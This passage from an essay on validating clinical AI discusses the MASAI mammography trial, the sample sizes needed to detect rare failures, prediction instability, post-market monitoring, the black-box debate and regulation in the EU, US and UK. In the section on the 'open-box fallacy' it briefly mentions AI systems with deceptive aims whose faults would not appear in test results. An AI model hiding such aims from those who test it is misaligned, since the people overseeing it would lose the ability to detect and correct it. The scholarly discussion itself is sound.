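MASAI is strong evidence that one way of using one network is safe in Swedish screening. All the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, and 16 mostly experienced radiologists read them at a single centre. They knew the risk scores and were told to recall women in the highest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The trial can't separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the extra attention that radiologists gave to high-risk images. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the results don't show how the network would perform alone.

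The trial also provides almost no information about why the network gives the scores it does. It included women who had already had breast cancer, who are more likely to develop it again. If the network raised their scores because it recognised traces of surgery, it would direct more attention to women at higher risk, which might improve the trial's results. This would not help in a clinic that screened only women without such a history. MASAI provides no evidence that the network does this, but its results would not rule it out.

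A hospital whose patients, machines and radiologists resemble those in Malmö may not need to know whether the network relies on tumours or on something that happened to appear alongside them. The more they differ from Malmö's, the more this matters.

### How many patients a rare failure needs

Suppose a tester is looking for one specific failure, such as a pneumonia network sending home a patient who then dies, and finds none in $n$ cases. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

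$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 cases without a failure. If there is one failure in $n$ cases, the upper bound on the rate is about $4.7/n$, so the tester needs about 47,000 cases.

Only patients whom the failure could affect count towards the required sample. If it affects a group that makes up 1% of patients, such as pregnant women, a general sample must include 3 million patients to contain 30,000 of them. A tester who suspects that this group is affected can avoid most of this work by collecting its records from many hospitals. Without that suspicion, the tester needs all 3 million patients and must then notice what the failures have in common.

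Even MASAI is small by this measure. The AI group had 420 known cancers. If the network gave a low score to every cancer in a subgroup that made up 1% of them, about four women would be affected, and four more interval cancers would be impossible to distinguish from chance.

The calculation also assumes that failures show up in the data, but the fault caused by the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records would not. A network that rated asthma patients as low-risk would be correct about almost all of them until hospitals acted on its predictions and withheld intensive care. Silent running would miss the fault because nobody acts on the predictions, and a trial could reveal it only by harming patients.

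### Equal accuracy, different risks for the same patient

Tests of results also average over patients, which can hide disagreement about individuals. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained 100 versions of each of several models and compared their predictions for the same 10,000 simulated patients. When each version learned from a different random sample of 500 patients, logistic regression and a network with two hidden layers had nearly the same average accuracy, at 73.4% and 73.0%.

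The table shows how far the predictions for one patient typically ranged across the versions, leaving out the most extreme 5%. It covers patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%.

| What differed between versions | Logistic regression | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of 500 training patients | 26 points | 49 points |
| Sample of 5,000 training patients | 8 points | 15 points |
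| Only the random numbers used in training (same 500 patients) | 0 points | 14 points |

With 500 training patients, one version of the network might give a patient a risk of 20% and another 69%, even though both would pass the same accuracy test. The last row shows the effect of chance within training alone, such as the random starting weights. Two developers using the same data and code could still produce networks whose risk estimates for the same patient differ by 14 percentage points.

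In this table, these random numbers have less than a third of the effect of changing the training patients, although Miller and Blume describe the two effects as comparable. Random numbers can also affect logistic regression, which varied by 8 points when Miller and Blume trained it with a similar randomised method. The simulation also favours logistic regression, because they generated the patients' outcomes with a logistic formula.

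In records from a trial of heart-attack treatments, where 7% of patients died within 30 days, they again found that the networks' predictions varied more than those of logistic regression. But the variation was greatest among patients whose risk was far above the treatment threshold of about 7%, so it often didn't change the decision. To measure changed decisions, Miller and Blume calculate how often two versions disagree about whether a patient is above the threshold. If 60 of 100 versions put a patient above it and 40 below, 2,400 of the 4,950 possible pairs disagree, or 48%.

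Developers can measure this instability before release by retraining the model, even if they don't know how it works. Averaging the predictions of many versions would remove most of the variation caused by random numbers, but not the variation caused by having too few training patients.

### Monitoring after release

A network that passed every earlier test can become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner, changes its laboratory methods or begins to treat different patients. Monitoring can detect this, but the results are hard to interpret because staff act on the network's warnings and change what happens to patients. Suppose the network correctly warns that 40 of 100 patients will have a cardiac arrest, and staff prevent 30 of those arrests. The 30 warnings will look like false alarms, so the network will seem less accurate than it is.

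The opposite can happen with sepsis. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which then count as evidence that the patient had sepsis. Wong and colleagues raise this problem in their 2026 study, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched to the new version, which makes a large effect less likely. Running both versions side by side without showing doctors the alerts would have been a better test, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

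Monitoring can also be slow. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. Those results apply to version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and a hospital that installs a later version has to judge how far they still apply. Companies can agree in advance with the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, on how they will change and retest a product after release. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 16.7% were reported to have such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

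*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 9.0% of documents for FDA-approved AI devices contained a prospective post-market surveillance study, which follows a device's performance after release. This frequently repeated figure comes from a scoping review of 692 devices, so it represents about 62 of them. All 692 reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The review counted only what the documents contained, and a company may monitor a device without mentioning it there, so the figure doesn't show that the other 91% go unmonitored. The same review found detailed performance results for only 46.1% of the devices, so the documents often omit even basic evidence.

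Reports of harm are no substitute for planned monitoring. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices had recorded adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, lower rates than for other devices cleared by the same route. AI devices may be safer, or people may seldom recognise and report their errors. A doctor who follows a wrong prediction, for example, may never learn that it was wrong. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that the FDA's database of adverse events has much missing or misleading information and doesn't record whether a model's training patients resembled the patients it is now used for.

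Recalls show that testing before release misses some faults. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 devices, 60 of which had 182 recalls between them. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

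## Whether a well-tested black box is enough: the arguments and the law

Testing a network's results can show that it works without showing why. Some philosophers and doctors think hospitals should accept such networks, because medicine already depends on treatments that nobody can fully explain.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The bioethicist Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, disagree with London's conclusion but cite other writers who add penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy to the list.

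A convincing explanation can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. A trial can show whether a treatment works even when the theory behind it is wrong or missing. London therefore argues, as summarised in Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), that researchers should test networks by the same standards as other medical interventions, preferably in randomised trials, and that a network that passes does not also need an explanation.

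London also argues that insisting on explanations can lead to more deaths. If a black box detects 900 of 1,000 cancers and a readable model detects 850, choosing the readable model means missing 50 more cancers. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients outweigh the risk. Rudin would reply that a careful developer can often close such a gap, at least for tables of patient data.

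### Why a drug trial transfers better than a model trial

A network receives whatever data the local cameras, laboratories and record systems produce, whereas a lithium tablet contains the same substance in every hospital. Grote argues that a network's performance can therefore fall sharply even at another hospital in the same city. He cites a network for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. It outperformed eye specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting.

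This example supports testing at each hospital more than it supports looking inside the network. Anyone could see that the images were ungradable without knowing how the network worked, and running the network silently for a period would have exposed the problem before patients depended on its results. Drug trial results don't transfer perfectly either, and Grote acknowledges that philosophers of science dispute how far they apply to other patients.

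The comparison with drugs is also weak because few drugs are complete black boxes. Doctors don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the body, so they take care with the dose when a patient's kidneys are failing. This partial knowledge helps them predict when a trial's average result will not hold.

Knowing what a network relies on could give a similar warning. Suppose a network predicts correctly for 950 of 1,000 patients, but for only 4 of the 20 who are on dialysis. A doctor who knows only that its overall accuracy is 95% has no reason to distrust its prediction for a dialysis patient. She would have a reason if she also knew that it relied heavily on creatinine, a waste product that dialysis removes from the blood. Testers could find the same fault from results alone, but only if they thought to check dialysis patients separately.

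Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines because operators need to know enough about how the machines work to control their failures. They also argue that explanations can make slow, expensive trials more efficient, because developers could use them to discard medically implausible models before testing on patients. Someone who accepts London's standard could agree, because the trial would still decide whether a model works. However, an unfaithful explanation could make a good model look implausible and lead developers to discard it.

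### Accurate warnings that doctors ignore

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's main reply to London is that an accurate program helps patients only if doctors act on its advice. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when following it would give better results. It is most common among experts, people who have seen the program make a mistake, and people who find the program opaque.

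In the cancer example, suppose doctors act on 80% of the black box's correct warnings and 90% of the readable model's.

| | Black box | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, of 1,000 | 900 | 850 |
| Correct warnings that doctors act on | 80% | 90% |
| Patients who benefit | 720 | 765 |

The less accurate model helps 45 more patients. On this argument, designers have a reason to prefer it even if the doctors' preference is only a prejudice.

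The conclusion depends on the invented percentages. Greater acceptance is not always an improvement, because doctors who accept a readable model more often may also accept more of its false alarms. In the experiments, explanations often raised clinicians' trust without helping them catch errors.

This reply is also closer to London's position than it first appears, because both use patient outcomes as the standard for evaluating a model. Grote credits London with insisting on patient outcomes rather than accuracy alone. A randomised trial comparing the two models in use would measure both their accuracy and the doctors' reactions, and both sides should accept its result. They disagree mainly about which model to prefer when no such trial exists, as is usually the case.

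### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that explanations cannot be the basis of trust in a network. Suppose a second program produces a heat map to explain a skin-cancer network's output. A doctor who trusts the network because of the map needs a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as hard to follow. If a third program explained the second, the doctor would need a reason to trust the third.

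They propose basing trust on the reliability of the process that produces the predictions, a view they call computational reliabilism. Grote lists its four grounds for trust:

1. Developers have verified and validated the model.
2. Its results hold up when conditions change.
3. It has a known history of successful and unsuccessful use.
4. Experts have contributed their knowledge.

The argument about the second program applies to post-hoc explanations but not to a score sheet, which needs no second program. Even for post-hoc explanations, a tester can stop the regress by checking the heat map directly, for example by covering the highlighted area and running the network again. If a good record is enough to justify trust in an opaque network, it should also be enough for an opaque explanation method, but most explanation methods have a poor or mixed record.

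Grote supports the four conditions in principle but finds them too vague to apply. They don't specify how accurate a medical model must be, or how large a change in circumstances it must withstand. Durán and Jongsma define a reliable model as one more likely to be correct than an unreliable one, so if an old model is right 55% of the time, a new one that is right 57% could count as reliable.

Durán and Jongsma themselves say that reliability is necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor's action. If a reliable network estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of dying in surgery, the doctor has good reason to believe the figure, but whether to operate also depends on what the patient wants and what the alternatives are. The doctor would still have to consider these even if everyone understood how the model worked.

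### The "false hope" of explanations

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam published one of the most cited attacks on explanations of medical AI, calling current approaches a "false hope" in the title. According to Cinà and colleagues, they accept that explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general, but object to using an explanation to judge the prediction for one patient, because doctors often cannot tell whether the explanation is sensible and so fall back on intuition.

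Cinà and colleagues reply that this criticism applies mainly to images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, a doctor can't tell whether the network recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. Inputs from hospital records have names, so a doctor who learns that a prediction depended on body mass index and glucose can consider whether that makes sense. Doctors already weigh conflicting evidence, such as a scan that suggests an infected mass and blood tests that show no sign of infection. They could treat an explanation as one more uncertain piece of evidence.

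But naming an input makes an explanation easier to read without making it more faithful, as the lactate models showed. Doctors also have some idea of how often a scan or a blood test gives a wrong result, but few explanation methods come with a similar estimate.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) argue in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that explanations can be useful even if they don't reproduce what the network computed, as simplified models are in science. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher with heat maps than with the network's predictions alone. The heat maps also made experts more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. In another study, by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change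 when its inputs changed.

The 2026 defence also proposes ways to reduce over-reliance. Software could make doctors wait 30 seconds, or record their own judgement, before it displays a prediction and its explanation. Hospitals could combine explanations with information about who built the system, how they looked for bias and where it is known to fail.

Senoner's result is better evidence than a rise in trust, because it includes the rejection of wrong predictions. But the wider evidence from clinicians is mixed, and even according to the 2026 defence, explanations may not reliably reveal when a network relies on a spurious correlation. Explanations are therefore better supported as an aid to decisions than as a means of verification.

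In one of the defence's own examples, a manager rejects an improvement to an organisation's equipment and says truthfully that there is no money, but his real reason is that the change might affect his own job. His stated reason justifies the decision, but it is a poor guide to what he will do next, because he would still refuse if money became available. Similarly, a doctor might read that a network predicts sepsis because of high lactate and agree that this is a good reason. But if the network was responding to an order for a blood culture, its prediction will not fall when the lactate does.

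### Doctors cannot fully explain themselves either

Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether people apply a double standard by demanding more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. People are often wrong about why they made a decision and invent reasons afterwards. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of admitting a patient to intensive care, a decision that often involves intuition or implicit bias.

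One reply is that colleagues can question a doctor. If a surgeon asks a radiologist if he noticed that the patient is on dialysis, the radiologist may look again and change his mind. This works even if he can't accurately describe how he reached his first opinion, because the question alerts him to a fact he had overlooked. Doctors can't question a network that returns only a probability. They can question a language model, but its account of its reasoning is often incomplete.

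Testers can, however, run a network a thousand times on the same patient's data, changing one value each time. They cannot do this with a doctor, who would remember the patient, get tired and guess the purpose of the test. It is therefore not clear that we have better access to the reasons behind a doctor's judgement than to those behind a network's prediction.

Two other differences matter more. A fault in one network can affect every hospital that uses it, whereas doctors make different mistakes from one another. AI can also spread quickly, which Cinà and colleagues give as a reason to oversee it more closely than other medical interventions.

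The other difference is how well success on one task predicts success on another. A hospital's text marker is unlikely to mislead a doctor who reads chest X-rays well. Gaps in an AI system's abilities are less predictable. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on many tasks. But on one complex task beyond the system's ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those who did not. An examination therefore reveals more about a doctor's general competence than about a model's.

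### The open-box fallacy

Konrad and colleagues define the "open-box fallacy" as the belief that insight into a model's internals should decide whether people may use it. They accept that such insight is useful evidence, but argue that a hospital can let a surgeon operate without a theory of her cognition. The hospital needs evidence that she is competent in a defined role, and a way to monitor her results, hold her responsible and withdraw her permission.

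They propose six conditions for using an AI system in a particular setting and rate how well existing rules in several fields meet them. The table gives their ratings for medicine, based mainly on US rules.

| Condition | What it requires | Rating for medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Permission covers one defined use | High |
| Independent checks | Others can test the outputs | High |
| Monitoring | Someone looks for failures after release | Low |
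| Accountability | A named party is responsible | High |
| Appeal | Affected people can get reasons and challenge a decision | Medium |
| Withdrawal | Set triggers restrict or stop the use | Medium |

A strong result on one condition cannot make up for failure on another. If $v_i$ is 1 when a system meets condition $i$ and 0 when it does not, the overall result is

$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min}=\min(v_1,\dots,v_6).$$

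A single zero blocks permission, so a pneumonia network with excellent trial results but no monitoring plan would fail, even if it were fully understood. The paper defends the use of black boxes, but this standard is demanding. Konrad and colleagues report that most AI medical devices lack planned surveillance, and say that this would block authorisation. If the missing documents mean that there is no plan, many devices already on the US market would have to be withdrawn.

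The ratings are their own judgements, not measurements. Their case against relying on a model's internals also depends partly on the 53-point gap in the hazard study by Basu's team, but that gap is between two different measures.

More seriously, monitoring and withdrawal work only after a failure has appeared. If a model had learned the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, patients could die before anyone noticed. Konrad and colleagues concede that internal evidence is necessary where it is the only reliable signal. They mean AI systems with deceptive aims, but the same reasoning applies to any fault that does not show up in results until it harms someone. The asthma fault is one of these, although testers might find it with a counterfactual test or a readable model, without decoding the network's internals.

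### What the law asks

The main EU, US and UK rules for medical AI mostly require information, human oversight and evidence that the product is safe and works, and none requires a developer to show what happens inside a network.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring interpretability. It treats many AI medical devices as high-risk. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that users can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their abilities and limits, staying aware of automation bias, and overriding or stopping them when necessary. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* notes that the Act sets no specific level of explainability and requires documentation and information for users instead of explanation tools. A doctor can interpret a predicted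 risk of 40% correctly if she knows which patients the model is for, how well calibrated it is and when it fails, even if nobody knows how it produced the number.

Manufacturers do not have to meet these duties yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

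The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions that affect them, including the logic behind those decisions and their likely consequences. Experts dispute whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The law's main restriction applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply when a doctor makes the final decision.

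US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers in its 2026 guidance, is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so does not rely primarily on the software. A score sheet could easily meet this condition, but a network that returns only a probability gives the professional little to review. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption.

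If a network fails this test, the FDA regulates it as a device. Grote notes that the agency places such models in a similar category to ultrasound and X-ray equipment. The company then has to satisfy the FDA's review, commonly through the 510(k) route. The principles of Good Machine Learning Practice, which the FDA issued with the Canadian and British regulators, cover data quality, transparency and human oversight, but they are guidance and do not require an account of a network's internal reasoning. US rules therefore give developers some incentive to build readable software, because it may avoid device review, but they also allow a black box to reach patients if it passes that review.

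In England, two NHS safety standards apply to health software: DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log, which lists possible harms and the measures against them, and a safety case, which is the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, points out that the standards were written for software with predictable rules and do not define what evidence of interpretability an AI system needs.

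Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposes adding explanations to the existing files at five stages. Before release, a developer would use SHAP to list the inputs that matter most across all patients and record any worrying ones in the hazard log. Counterfactual checks and explanations of individual cases would show whether the model behaves as clinicians expect. Clinicians would then assess whether they can use the explanations, and the safety case would summarise the findings. After release, the hospital would watch for changes in the explanations that might mean the model needs retraining.

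The proposal illustrates this with a simulated sepsis warning system and does not test whether the added evidence makes patients safer. It would create a record that someone checked for bad reasons behind the model's predictions, which current standards do not require. But it accepts SHAP, LIME and heat maps as safety evidence without requiring proof that they are faithful to the model, so a safety officer could file a reassuring heat map for a network that relies on a chest drain. The counterfactual checks are the most useful part, because they test the network's behaviour directly.
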